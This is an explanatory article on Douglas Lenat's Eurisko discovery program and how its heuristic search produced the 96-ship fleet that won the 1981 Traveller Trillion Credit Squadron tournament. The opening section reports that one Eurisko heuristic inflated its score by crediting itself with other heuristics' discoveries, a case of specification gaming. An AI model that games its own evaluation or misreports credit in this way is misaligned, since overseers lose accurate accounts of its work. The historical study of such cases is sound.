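# Eurisko's Traveller fleets and the heuristic that credited itself

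## The program and the game before 1981

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work in 1976 on Eurisko, a computer program for making discoveries. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search, and could also examine, alter and create them. Lenat tried it on mathematics, circuit design and several other fields, but it is best known for its use in the space wargame Traveller. Fleets that Lenat designed with its help won a Traveller tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 by exploiting the rules. One of the program's heuristics also reached nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of things other heuristics had found. AI researchers now call this kind of behavior specification gaming, which means scoring well by the letter of a rule or measure while missing what its designers intended.

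### AM and its stall

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that Lenat wrote in 1976 to explore elementary mathematics. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981) reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics for proposing new concepts, filling in facts about them and judging which were interesting. One heuristic applied to any function with two inputs of the same kind, and suggested studying the case where the two inputs are identical. Addition then yields doubling, and multiplication yields squaring. Another applied to tests that almost never came out true, such as whether two sets are equal, and suggested looser versions. AM loosened the equality test by deleting part of its code, so that it checked only whether two sets had the same number of elements. This led AM to the concept of number. In its longest run, which took an hour of processor time, AM defined about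 200 concepts and got as far as prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. It noticed such regularities in examples but did not prove them.

Then the quality of its ideas collapsed. Lenat counted 125 of the first 200 new concepts as acceptable, meaning that mathematicians already had names for them and that AM had found some nontrivial conjecture about them. Of the next 300, only 29 passed. By that point AM was working on prime numbers with heuristics about sets. As an experiment Lenat added one new heuristic by hand, to the effect that conjectures about a concept are more promising when they involve the operations that went into its definition (so primes go with multiplication, not addition). The share of good concepts in the later batch rose from 9 to 11 percent. Lenat estimated that AM would need a few tens of such additions to keep up its early pace, and concluded that a discovery program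 has to go on learning heuristics as it enters new territory. (He later put much of AM's success, and its stall, down to the programming language he had used.)

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) presents the resulting plan as a cycle. A researcher, human or machine, gathers examples of a new concept, looks for patterns, turns them into hypotheses to test, and coins definitions that make the most useful hypotheses shorter to state. AM carried out these steps, and Eurisko added two rarer ones: distilling new heuristics from experience and changing the form in which the program recorded its knowledge.

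### Units, slots and Worth

Lenat's 1983 journal article *EURISKO* gives the fullest description of the program. Eurisko stored each concept, such as the union of two sets, a laser, a task or a heuristic, in its own record, which Lenat called a unit. Each unit consisted of named fields, or slots, that each held one kind of information. The unit EnergyGun, for example, described a weapon in Traveller. Its IsA slot listed the classes the weapon belonged to, its Generalizations slot listed broader concepts, and its AttackInfo slot pointed to a second unit containing the numbers for hitting a target. Specific units inherited information from general ones through these links. When a fact about weapons in general changed, only the general unit needed editing, and EnergyGun picked up the change the next time a rule looked it up. Slots had units too. The unit for IsA recorded that its inverse was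 a slot called Examples, so adding an entry to either slot added a matching entry to the other.

Two slots, Worth and MyWorth, hold scores from 0 to 1000. Worth rates the thing the unit describes, so EnergyGun's Worth reflects how useful energy guns are on a ship. MyWorth rates the unit as a piece of the program, by such measures as how little processor time it has wasted and how many interesting analogies it has led to. EnergyGun started at 500 on both. Its MyWorth fell to 400 after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons without success. Its Worth fell to 100 because simulated ships with energy guns kept losing. When several heuristics fitted a task and little else separated them, Eurisko preferred the one with the highest Worth.

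The prefix "My" marks any slot that treats the unit as a data structure. EnergyGun's MyCreator slot contains "DLenat" because Lenat typed the unit in. If a heuristic had made the unit, the slot would contain the heuristic's name. A slot called Creator would instead name the inventor of the energy gun. Two other slots record when the unit was created, 4 June 1981 at 16:19, and how, by editing a copy of the unit for nuclear missiles. These records took up memory, but Lenat thought them worthwhile because heuristics could look for patterns in everything a certain person had entered or a certain heuristic had tried to make. The self-crediting heuristic would later enter its own name in credit records of this general kind.

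### The agenda, and heuristics that work on heuristics

Eurisko ran as three loops, one inside another. The outermost loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes, hours or, rarely, days of processor time. Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority, and the middle loop took tasks from it. Each task was small, such as finding examples of a concept or working out what a circuit did, and came with reasons for doing it. Before starting the top task, the program rechecked those reasons. If they were out of date and the task's priority had dropped below that of the next task, the program put it back in the list and tried again.

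The innermost loop gathered the heuristics that might help. It looked first at those attached to the current concept and then at those attached to progressively broader concepts, because a heuristic about operations in general also applies to any particular operation. It ran the ones whose conditions held until they had all finished or the task had used up its allowance of time and space. Afterwards, the program noted which heuristics had succeeded, how long the work had taken and whether the task deserved another attempt.

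AM's heuristics could not change, but in Eurisko a heuristic was a unit like any other, with a Worth, a creator and a record of its past performance. Lenat also divided each heuristic's condition and action among many small slots. A quick test, IfPotentiallyRelevant, screened out most heuristics, and a slower one, IfTrulyRelevant, determined whether the rest applied. Separate action slots held conjectures to propose, new concepts to define and messages to print for the user.

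Because heuristics were units, anything that worked on units could also work on heuristics. In one episode Lenat describes, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, which triggered another heuristic that recommends generalising any operator with a good record. Eurisko produced a variant of H12 whose quick test joined its parts with OR instead of AND. The variant passed the quick test much more often than the original but was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted the variant and then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the program permanently.

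By April 1981, according to Lenat, Eurisko had produced over 300 heuristics about heuristics, compared with 25 that people had written by hand since work on the program began. That total is little guide to their quality. Lenat later published a fuller count for mathematics, where the program considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours of running. Two hundred of them proved interesting, and 11 were valuable new heuristics.

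Eurisko treated heuristics about heuristics like any other heuristics, and some could apply to themselves. Its control loops were units, as its heuristics were. Lenat designed them that way so that Eurisko could improve its own control code, although he concedes that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

### Traveller, High Guard and the trillion-credit contest

Traveller is a science-fiction role-playing game that Game Designers' Workshop, a publisher in Normal, Illinois, released in 1977. Its first ship rules covered small craft. Rules for large warships came in a supplement called High Guard, which the fan magazine Freelance Traveller dates to 1979, with a revision in 1980. The revision completely replaced the chapters on ship construction and combat, according to Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard*. The 1981 tournament presumably used the revised rules. A player called petedavies, who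 searched for the tournament's documents some 35 years later, thought so too but could not confirm it. He also found conflicting accounts of whether the organisers applied any extra rules of their own.

Trillion Credit Squadron, or TCS, was the tournament format built on High Guard. Each player designed a war fleet on a budget of one trillion credits, the game's currency, and the fleets then fought. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post on the subject, recounts three such contests in the United States in 1981: one at the Origins convention in San Mateo, California, and two at Gen Con conventions in New Jersey and Wisconsin. No play-off linked them. The Origins contest, held over the Fourth of July weekend, was a knockout of six rounds. After each battle the winner's fleet returned to its original condition, so losses did not carry over to the next round.

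Fleets also had to meet a scenario. For 1981, *Note to Self* lists these conditions:

- **Technology level 12.** Traveller rates a society's industry on a numbered scale, and a higher number unlocks better drives, computers and weapons. Players in the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* cite the TCS book for a maximum of 12 in 1981, rising to 13 in 1982 and 14 in 1983.
- **Jump-3 and 1-G.** These are minimum ratings for faster-than-light travel and for ordinary acceleration.
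- **100 pilots.** Since every ship needed one, a fleet could have at most 100 ships.
- **Refuelling from gas giants.** Some ships had to be able to skim fuel from a planet's atmosphere and process it. Lenat gives the requirement as ships with at least a tenth of the fleet's total fuel tonnage.

Jump fuel takes up a tenth of a ship's tonnage for each point of jump rating, so Jump-3 takes up 30 percent, although the TCS rules let designers put that fuel in drop tanks, external tanks that a ship could jettison before a fight. The technology limit still allowed very large ships, because High Guard ties the size of a hull to the computer that controls it, and the best computer at level 12 can handle anything under a million tons. Some players tried to get around the pilot limit with robots. Housman, a tournament organiser, asks for a more specific ban on them in the draft *Trillion Credit Squadron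 Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982).

Lenat counts about 50 parameters for each ship, each with some ten possible values, and up to 100 distinct ships in a fleet. That gives roughly 10^50 designs for a single ship, before excluding those the rules forbid. The parameters also interact. More armour costs money and adds weight, so the ship needs bigger engines and more fuel or becomes more sluggish. Lenat considered the design space far too big for systematic or random search. He also found most of the battles tactically trivial, because the ship designs largely determined the result.

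### How a battle worked

At the start of each round, each player divided their fleet into a line of battle and a reserve behind it. Ships in the line did the fighting and screened the reserve. The enemy could break through and fire on the reserve only when no ship in the line could still fire an offensive weapon. After forming their lines, the players rolled for initiative, settled whether the range was short or long, and declared any special measures, such as an attempt to escape by jumping.

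A battery was a group of small weapons of one type that fired and took damage as one. Each battery had a factor that expressed its strength. The largest weapon was the spinal mount, a single gun so big that the designer had to build the ship around it. For each shot the attacker threw two dice and needed at least a certain score. Eurisko's own unit for the energy gun lists the required score at short range as 8 for the weakest battery, falling to 4 for the strongest. At long range the entry is "Impossible".

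*Algorithmic warfare in High Guard* (2022), a post on the wargaming blog RockyMountainNavy, describes several modifiers to the throw. The side with the better computer gained an advantage equal to the difference between the two computers' ratings. Small targets were harder to hit, and the target's agility, its rating for dodging, counted directly against the attacker. To calculate agility, the designer took the energy left after supplying weapons, screens and computer, divided it by one percent of the ship's tonnage, and rounded down. A 10,000-ton ship had agility 2 whether it had 250 energy points to spare or 299. The rating could not exceed that of the ship's ordinary drive.

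Agility greatly reduced the chance of a hit. If the computers are equal and size makes no difference, the strongest energy battery needs a 4 before agility is counted. Against agility 2 it needs a 6 and hits 72 percent of the time. Against agility 6 it needs a 10 and hits 17 percent of the time. The weakest battery, which starts from 8, cannot hit a target of agility 5 or more.

A hit still had to get through the target's active defences, which called for a second throw, and only then did the attacker roll for damage. Which defences counted, and which damage tables applied, depended on the weapon:

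| Weapon | Defences against it | Damage tables |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers and energy weapons | Sandcasters, which throw up a cloud of particles | Surface explosion |
| Nuclear missiles | Sandcasters, beam weapons, repulsors, nuclear dampers | Surface explosion and radiation |
| Particle accelerators | Armour alone | Surface explosion and radiation |
| Meson guns | Meson screens and the shape of the hull | Radiation and interior explosion |

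Armour did not prevent hits, but it reduced their damage. Low totals on the damage roll hurt the target and high ones spared it, so the defender added the ship's armour factor to the roll. Meson guns ignored armour. Any battery of factor 9 or less added another 6 to the roll, but nuclear missiles subtracted 6 on the surface table. If a ship has armour 9 and the attacker throws a 7, the average for two dice, the total is 22 for a battery of lasers and 16 for a battery of nuclear missiles. Enough armour could make a weapon harmless. In a comment on Housman's draft, a reader with the initials BE gives the example of armour 20, against which even a throw of 2, the attacker's best, has no effect.

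Damage wore a ship down gradually. A weapon hit destroyed one battery, whatever its size, unless the ship had only one battery of that type, in which case the hit lowered the battery's factor. Hits on the power plant cut agility, making the ship easier to hit. Fuel hits drained the tanks, and a ship with no fuel could neither fire nor manoeuvre, though Housman complains that the rules on how much fuel each hit removed were unclear. High Guard recorded crew size only as a power of ten, with one code for 10 to 99 people and the next for 100 to 999. Damage lowered the code, a method that even Traveller Wiki calls "rather unrealistic". Lenat describes the effect a little differently, as a fall to the next power of ten below, from 370 people to 100 or from 82 to 10. Critical hits, by contrast, could shatter the fuel tanks or vaporise the ship outright.

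The rules also allowed a damaged ship to leave the line, trade places with one in the reserve, undergo repairs there and return. Housman thought the repairs unrealistically fast. According to Lenat, though, players had used the exchange only in desperation, near the end of almost deadlocked battles when they had little left but fuel tenders. Missiles cost nothing and weighed nothing, and a turret could reload without limit, because the rules mentioned magazines but never covered them. Some battles therefore had no natural end. Housman reports that some games ran for 550 rounds without a result, that others got through three rounds in five hours, and that organisers disagreed about which surviving ships to count when they had to name a winner.

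### The case for twenty big ships

Experienced players largely agreed on what made a good fleet. According to Lenat, nearly all the entrants in 1981 brought about 20 ships, each with a huge spinal mount, low armour, fairly high agility and a large number of secondary energy weapons. Split evenly, the budget would give each of these ships 50 billion credits, compared with 10 billion per ship in a full fleet of 100.

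As *Algorithmic warfare in High Guard* points out, two provisions in the rules favoured large ships. Small batteries had a 6-point handicap, so they damaged an opponent gradually and seldom scored a critical hit. Spinal mounts escaped the handicap and also earned extra damage rolls in proportion to their size. The post gives the example of a dreadnought from a Traveller supplement. If its meson gun hits and gets past the defences, the attacker makes 17 rolls on the radiation table and another 17 on the interior explosion table, which could cripple or destroy a ship. Only a very large hull can hold such a gun, so the best strategy seemed to be to buy the largest guns available and as many hulls as the remaining money allowed.

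Lenat thought most designers were applying analogues of rules that hold in real life, where navies had long built their battle fleets around a limited number of powerful ships. *Star Wars*, which came out within months of Traveller, also influenced expectations. Housman recalls that many people expected "shiny wedge shaped 'Star Destroyers'" to win the tournaments.

Lenat reports that the game's own designers had checked this intuition with a detailed linear programming model, and that their computer runs convinced them that the best fleet consisted of about 20 behemoths. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best mix of ingredients under a set of limits, such as the fleet with the most firepower for a trillion credits. It assumes that each additional unit of an ingredient adds a fixed amount to both the cost and the result.

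It is hard to know how much weight the model deserved, because Lenat mentions it only briefly and does not say what quantity the designers maximised or how they represented combat. But the assumption of fixed amounts suits High Guard poorly. A reader commenting under *Note to Self* noted that many of the construction and combat charts were non-linear, and the rules above support this. Agility moves only in whole points. Crews of 99 and 101 differ by a whole damage code. Each added point of armour helps somewhat, until one more point makes an entire class of weapons useless. A linear model has to smooth out these steps, so its results could match what experienced players already believed and still miss a design that sat exactly at one of the thresholds.

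## June 1981: how Eurisko and Lenat searched for a fleet

Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships with spinal mounts, fairly fast and moderately armoured, much like the fleets experienced players favoured. The search ended with nearly a hundred smaller ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with missiles. Lenat's 1983 article on the program describes the steps in between, and two of his other papers help to show how much of the work the program did.

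### Entering the game

Lenat first entered 146 units by hand. Many described equipment, such as MesonGun and SandCaster, or the types of damage a ship could suffer. Others held limits on a design. NEnergyGuns, for instance, allows a ship anything from no energy guns to one for every hundred tons, and records how much power the guns need. A few units covered general ideas, including what a game is and what it means to run a simulation. Lenat later added tic-tac-toe and Go to make sure these were general.

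A simulated battle also needed a way to stop, since some Traveller battles had no natural end. Lenat wrote three heuristics for this. One checked whether the battle was over, another projected the outcome, and the third looked for endless loops. They worked partly by tracking the relative strength of the two sides. If the same side was always ahead and its lead kept growing, Eurisko projected a win for that side. If the strengths barely changed over several rounds, it projected a draw.

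Eurisko had no separate mode for playing Traveller and handled it as the same sort of task as finding examples of prime numbers. The unit for fighting a fleet battle had no entries in its Examples slot, so a general heuristic added a task to the Games agenda to find some. Lenat pointed to the Games topic with the cursor, and the program reached this task after a few with higher priority. To produce each example, it designed fleets and then simulated a battle between them.

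### From a battle to a design rule

In each cycle Eurisko altered a fleet, simulated a battle with it and tried to extract a rule from the result. Its mutation operators changed features such as the number, size and weapons of the ships. The TCS rules and formulas limited which fleets the program could generate, and it discarded any illegal ones before simulating them.

The first mutations were random, but heuristics from other fields also guided the search. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat describes the heuristic of studying whatever gives a function an extreme value. In mathematics it had led AM to the prime numbers, which have only two divisors. In fleet design it led Eurisko early on to consider ships with extreme values for agility, armour or variety of weapons. Another heuristic was to split any definition that joins two conditions with AND. Applied to a ship's military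 capabilities, it separated offence from defence.

After a battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets. The fleets were often similar, so most differences were in the design of individual ships. The program then wrote several candidate rules, any one of which would have been enough to prefer the winning design. Suppose the winner's ships have armour 9 and agility 3, and the loser's have armour 6 and agility 5. "More armour is better" and "less agility is better" both fit the result. Eurisko first checked the candidates against any relevant battles it had recorded. If more than one candidate still fit, it designed new fleets that each followed one candidate and violated the others. In this example, one fleet would combine heavy armour with high agility, and another would combine light armour with low agility. If the heavily armoured fleet won, Eurisko would keep the rule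 about armour.

Lenat says this procedure involved no new techniques. He attributes its apparent power to the choice of slots, which made it easy to state rules about ship design.

Sometimes fleet A beat fleet B, B beat C, and C beat A. None of the three was the best, and the battles supported rules that contradicted one another. Eurisko kept all these candidate rules but lowered their Worth somewhat. It treated the circle like a local maximum (a design that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere) and tried a very different fleet next.

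The search soon showed that more ships, more armour and smaller ships were better. Eurisko turned lessons like these into heuristics that applied only to ship design under the 1981 rules, and used them to restrict later mutations. Lenat does not report a run of the fleet search with random mutation alone, which would show how much these heuristics helped. He does report such a comparison for a simulation of evolving animals. Random mutation produced almost no progress there, while heuristics that changed related traits together, such as thickening both fur and body fat, produced rapid progress. This result makes his account of the fleet search more plausible, but it comes from a different problem.

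Each new fleet fought the previous one and a few randomly chosen ancestors, so the search tested it only against Eurisko's own designs. The starting fleet did at least resemble what human players would bring.

### The energy gun

The energy gun shows how this worked in practice, and how it could go wrong. Its Worth fell from 500 to 100 because of armour. Over many tens of simulations it turned out that a ship could buy enough armour to make energy guns harmless. Almost all of Eurisko's ships then carried that much, and those that relied on energy guns lost. (The smaller fall in the unit's MyWorth had a separate cause, the fruitless search for analogies.)

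Eurisko drew a different lesson from the losses. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, and the program produced a heuristic that a weapon with no chance of hitting at one of the ranges is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat calls this a correct heuristic that the program reached by mistake. The main problem was armour, but the advice is sound because a long-range battle makes every energy gun in the fleet useless.

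The mistake could easily arise because an energy gun always has both weaknesses, so its defeats fit either explanation. Testing a weapon that armour could stop but that worked at long range would have distinguished between the two explanations. Lenat does not say whether Eurisko tried this.

The score of 100 also depended on the opposition. Eurisko's later fleets had heavy armour, but most human entrants that July brought ships with low armour, against which energy guns might have done much better. So although the score fairly summarized the simulated battles, it was not necessarily a good forecast for the tournament.

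### "Nearly extreme" designs

The most general result of the search was a heuristic Lenat calls "nearly extreme". In almost all fleet design decisions, the heuristic was to choose a value close to an extreme but not at it. Lenat gives three examples from the final fleet. The main ships had agility 2, slightly above the minimum. They carried one weapon of each small type, rather than none or many. The fleet had 96 of the 100 ships the rules allowed.

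*HG Starships*, a collection of Traveller mailing-list posts by Munn, Clark and colleagues, reproduces the winning fleet's ship list, which largely supports these examples. It has 96 ships, four short of the limit on pilots. (Lenat's 1982 journal version of *The Nature of Heuristics* has "93 instead of 95", so the later figures look more reliable.) Each of the 75 main ships has agility 2, many missile batteries, and a single battery each of lasers, energy weapons and sandcasters. Even a weapon with a Worth of 100 was therefore kept on the ships. Lenat says the lone laser was there to absorb enemy damage, which suggests why one battery could be better than none.

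Other choices in the fleet fit the heuristic less well. Ten of the support ships have agility 0, the minimum, and Lenat describes the armour of the main ships as "maximal". The heuristic is also vague, since it leaves open which end of a range to aim for and how close to get.

Even so, this crude rule could have saved a great deal of work. If a designer considers only the second-lowest and second-highest value of each of the 50 parameters, the number of possible ships falls from roughly 10^50 to 2^50, or about 10^15, which is still far too many to simulate. This calculation is idealised because it assumes ten values per parameter, while some parameters have fewer and others have no upper limit.

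### The lifeboat that nothing could hit

Eurisko found some of the oddest elements of the fleet by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise awful fleet included a tiny, unarmoured and extremely agile ship built purely for defence. The enemy destroyed everything else but could not hit this "lifeboat", round after round. Its agility alone was enough to stop the weaker batteries from hitting it, and the penalty for firing at small targets ruled out more. A fleet reduced to such a ship could not win, but the program would have counted the battle as a draw because the two sides' strengths were no longer changing.

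Eurisko turned the episode into a design rule that the fleet should include one such ship. A very general heuristic then led it to search for something that could destroy that ship, in case an opponent had the same idea. The search eventually produced a vessel of moderate size with no armour, the slowest engines possible and the largest available computer. Its only weapon was an enormous particle accelerator, which was easy to aim but which players usually ignored because thick armour made it less effective. Any normally armed ship would quickly have destroyed the vessel, so it was useful only for hunting lifeboats.

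*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* gives a slightly different account of the agile ship, attributing it to the heuristic of looking at extreme cases. The two accounts are compatible. That heuristic may well have put an extremely agile ship into a fleet, but nothing in Lenat's description suggests that the program had predicted what would happen when the rest of the fleet was gone.

### Hours, battles and dates

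Lenat gives two totals for the computing time. The 1982 version of *The Nature of Heuristics*, which covers only the first tournament, reports roughly 500 processor hours on a Xerox Dolphin. The 1983 article reports 1,300 hours on a Xerox 1100, which is the Dolphin's product number. The journal received that article in August 1982 and a revised version in October, so the larger total also covers work on the second tournament's fleet.

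Neither paper says how many battles Eurisko simulated. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, an article by a freelance writer who interviewed Lenat, states that the winning fleet of 1981 emerged after weeks of experiments and "some 10,000" battles of two to thirty minutes each. Lenat's 1983 article gives the same range of times. How many battles could fit depends on their average length:

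| Average length of a battle | Battles in 500 hours | Battles in 1,300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 15,000 | 39,000 |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 7,800 |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 | 2,600 |

Fitting 10,000 battles into 500 hours would mean an average of three minutes per battle, close to the minimum, with no time left for designing fleets or analysing results. In 1,300 hours, the average could be nearly eight minutes. Johnson's number is therefore more believable as a total for both tournaments than for the first alone. It could also be a mix-up, because Lenat elsewhere mentions "ten thousand hours" of experience running Eurisko on all its subjects. Whichever figure is right, the program tested only a tiny fraction of the possible fleets.

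The energy gun's unit dates from the afternoon of 4 June 1981, and Lenat created the unit for its attack values 14 minutes later. Both began as copies of missile units, so he had started entering the game before then. But no simulated battle could have included energy guns until that afternoon, 30 days before 4 July. If 14 minutes per unit was typical, all 146 would have taken about 34 hours of typing. One interval is weak evidence, but it suggests that entering the units took days rather than months.

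One machine would have had to run for almost 17 hours a day to reach 500 hours in 30 days. Lenat describes overnight runs of about 12 hours, which would give 360 hours in a month on one machine, but he also says that he sometimes used more than one. He could therefore have reached 500 hours by using a second machine on some nights or running some of the time by day, but 1,300 hours would have required three or four machines every night.

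That leaves some 800 hours after the first tournament, which are harder to date. According to Johnson, Lenat recalled that the organisers announced the final rules for 1982 only a week or so before the event. Using 800 hours in a week would take about five machines running day and night. Either Lenat had that many available, or Eurisko did much of its Traveller work between the tournaments, before the final rules came out.

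### Lenat's mornings and the 60/40 split

After about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. For this reason he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone.

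His 1983 article credits the program with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the significance of most of them. It credits Lenat with recognising the significance of the rest and occasionally spotting errors that would otherwise have wasted a great deal of time. The 1982 paper gives the same percentages but not this division of labour. It also says that Eurisko "(working with the author)" had found the flaws in the game, and the 1983 version of that sentence omits the words in brackets. The later account therefore gives the program more of the credit for the ideas.

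A fighter normally needs a carrier to bring it to the battle. Eurisko came up with fighters that had just enough equipment to make the journey themselves and then jettisoned it. This tactic was very powerful under the TCS rules, but in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* Lenat says the program discovered it more or less by accident and "did not properly appreciate its significance". In the same passage he writes that a heuristic "caused us to consider" using warships as fuel tenders, which leaves open whether the idea came from the program or from the people reading its output.

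Lenat had also shaped the search before it began. He chose the game, wrote the units, supplied the starting fleet and wrote the heuristics that determined when a battle was over. He had never played Traveller, but he did have advice. "I simply talked to people about it," he told Johnson. If the choice of slots gave the rule-finding procedure its power, as Lenat believed, then part of that power came from Lenat himself, because he had entered the ship-design units.

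None of this is enough to calculate a percentage. Lenat does not explain how he arrived at 60, and his papers contain no list of the heuristics he removed or rewarded. He also does not report running the program without his morning reviews, or designing a fleet himself with only the battle simulator. Those experiments would have shown what each could do without the other. Their contributions are hard to separate because when Lenat rewarded a heuristic, the program became more likely to use it the following night, so anything it found then was partly a result of his choice. With one review per 12 hours of machine time, the 500 hours of running included about 40 reviews.

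If Lenat and Eurisko were both necessary, a percentage has no clear meaning, because removing either one would have lost the tournament. But it is uncertain whether both were necessary. Lenat reports that a similar, less extreme fleet took second place in July, and neither he nor *Note to Self*, which also mentions the runner-up, says anything about a computer program behind it.

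## July 1981: the winning fleet and why the rules favoured it

Lenat took 96 ships to the Origins tournament in San Mateo. Seventy-five were copies of one design, a heavily armoured asteroid full of missile launchers, named Eurisko after the program. The other 21 were specialised ships of five kinds, which stayed in reserve throughout the tournament.

Game Designers' Workshop reported the result in its house magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*. Designers & Dragons' *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society v1 Index* lists an unsigned two-page item, "Trillion Credit Squadron Winners", in issue 10, from 1981. Many players later forgot about it. When Munn and colleagues discussed the fleet on a mailing list in 1995, one of them insisted that the magazine had never printed the winning designs. Another, Clark, who owned the issue, wrote that Lenat's fleet was described there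 as the "most unique" and that the item did not mention a computer. The fleet list that players circulate today came from a third member, who had found it in a fan group's file. It matches Clark's summary of the printed version in numbers of ships and nearly matches it in tonnages, so it is probably reliable apart from a few slips, such as an impossible drive rating for the Wasp.

| Class | Ships | Tons each | Armour | Agility | Main weapon | List price each (billion credits) | Job |
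|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 18 | 2 | Many small missile batteries | 13.03 | Line of battle |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 11 | 4 | Seven large missile batteries | 17.58 | Tanker; carries a Wasp |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 14 | 0 | Meson gun (spinal mount) | 22.29 | Destroying heavily armoured ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 11 | 0 | Particle accelerator (spinal mount) | 27.80 | Hunting lifeboats; carries a Wasp and a Bee |
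| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 18 | 6 | One large missile battery | 0.90 | Lifeboat |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 10 | 0 | Two small missile batteries | 0.13 | Unclear |

High Guard uses letters for ratings above 9, and the Eurisko's armour is rated J. *Note to Self* gives this as 19. However, the conversion table in McKinney's (2008) *High Guard III*, a draft revision of the rulebook, skips the letter I, which makes J equal to 18. Lenat describes the jobs of the lifeboat and its hunter. In the forum thread *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, collins355 and other players inferred most of the other ships' jobs from their equipment.

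### Was the fleet legal?

At list price the fleet costs 1.227 trillion credits, well over the limit. The 75 Euriskos alone cost 977 billion, which leaves almost nothing within the limit for the other ships. A flat discount of 20 percent would reduce the total to 981 billion.

The rules did include such a discount, but only on repeated ships. In McKinney's version, the first ship of a class costs the full price and each identical ship after it costs 80 percent of that. Pricing the six classes this way gives a total of 0.998 trillion credits, about 2.2 billion under the limit. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a player who rebuilt the Eurisko under the older rules applied the same reduction and added a designer's fee of 1 percent for each class. Including that fee and the separate cost of the fleet's drop tanks brings the total to 0.999 trillion. McKinney's draft is much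 later than the tournament, but a total this close to the limit is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The discount barely favoured a large fleet over a small one. Twenty identical ships would cost 81 percent of their list price, and 75 would cost just over 80 percent.

Players in the same thread could see no use for the Bee, a fighter with agility 0, and one suggested that the program had added it just to use up its budget. But the three Bees together cost only a third of a billion credits, and even the strictest calculation of the budget leaves enough for another Wasp. The program could have spent the money better if that had been its aim. The Bee may also have been illegal, because it has an asteroid hull, which McKinney's draft forbids for craft under 100 tons. If the 1980 rulebook had the same ban, the referees missed it.

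One of the players in collins355's thread quotes tournament rules that allow 200 pilots, not the 100 in other accounts. If that is right, the fleet was well under the limit. But Lenat, who had to follow the rules, describes his 96 ships as just short of a maximum of 100.

The refuelling rule seems to have determined part of the fleet's composition. An asteroid cannot skim a gas giant, so the required tenth of the fleet's fuel had to be in ships with other hulls, and only the Garters and Quellers had those. Counting internal tanks alone, these seven ships hold 13 percent of the fuel. The Garters hold only 6 percent, so the Quellers had to be streamlined too. If drop tanks count, the seven ships hold 10.7 percent, and removing any one of them would have put the fleet below the required tenth. At McKinney's prices, a Queller's streamlined hull costs about 2.4 billion credits, compared with 15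 million for an asteroid of the same size.

### Drop tanks and a one-way trip

Each Eurisko carried its jump fuel in a drop tank outside the hull, which explains why the list gives the ship a jump rating of 5 although technology level 12 allows only 3. A jump-3 drive takes up 4 percent of a ship's tonnage, and a jump-5 drive takes up 6 percent. With its 5,550-ton tank attached, the ship displaces 16,650 tons and needs a 666-ton drive for jump-3. Without the tank it displaces 11,100 tons, and the same drive is 6 percent of that, enough for jump-5.

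The design could not have worked with jump-3 fuel inside the hull. An asteroid hull of the type Lenat used must keep 35 percent of its volume as solid rock, and the added armour takes up another 26 percent. That leaves 4,329 tons. The fuel would take 3,330 of those, leaving 999 tons, but the power plant alone needs 1,665.

In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, one player argues that using drop tanks to meet the jump requirement broke the rules and that the referees should have disqualified the fleet. Another replies that the organisers did not forbid the tanks until 1983. The second player has the better case. Participants in the thread *What is a Safari Ship?* point out that High Guard included a warship with a large drop tank, and the TCS book has a section on external fuel.

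Even so, the tanks defeated the purpose of the requirement, which was presumably to make players build fleets that could travel between stars. Once Lenat's fleet arrived, it could not leave without new tanks. Hagler, another member of the 1995 mailing list, joked that an enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw, and wait a month for the ships to run out of power. A participant in *What is a Safari Ship?* imagines a tournament in which the survivors of each battle have to jump three parsecs to reach the next. A fleet that depended on drop tanks would have forfeited the second round. But at Origins the organisers restored the winner's fleet after every battle, so the weakness never mattered.

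### Armour from asteroids

In McKinney's table, a metal hull costs 50,000 to 120,000 credits a ton, depending on its shape. A "buffered planetoid", an asteroid with extra rock left in place as protection, costs 750 credits a ton. The cheaper hull helped but was not decisive, because the armour Lenat added to the rock cost about 4.3 billion credits, a third of the ship's list price.

The more important advantage was that a buffered planetoid could have more armour than a metal ship. A designer could add armour only up to the fleet's technology level, which was 12, but a buffered planetoid came with 6 points that did not count towards this limit. The Eurisko's armour of 18 was therefore the legal maximum, while no metal ship in the tournament could go above 12.

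Those extra 6 points changed the results of enemy fire dramatically. The total on a damage roll was two dice plus the target's armour, and lasers and energy guns added 6 more, which nuclear missiles avoided on the surface table. The reader BE's comments on Housman's draft imply that a total of 22 or more did nothing. If every lower total did some damage, the chance that a hit had any effect was:

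| Target's armour | Nuclear missile | Laser or energy gun |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (best metal hull) | 83 percent | 8 percent |
| 14 (Cisor) | 58 percent | 0 |
| 18 (Eurisko) | 8 percent | 0 |

The last column shows why Eurisko's simulations made energy guns look worthless. Armour 14 made a ship immune to them, and only an asteroid could have it. The Cisor has exactly 14, which suggests that the search had found this threshold.

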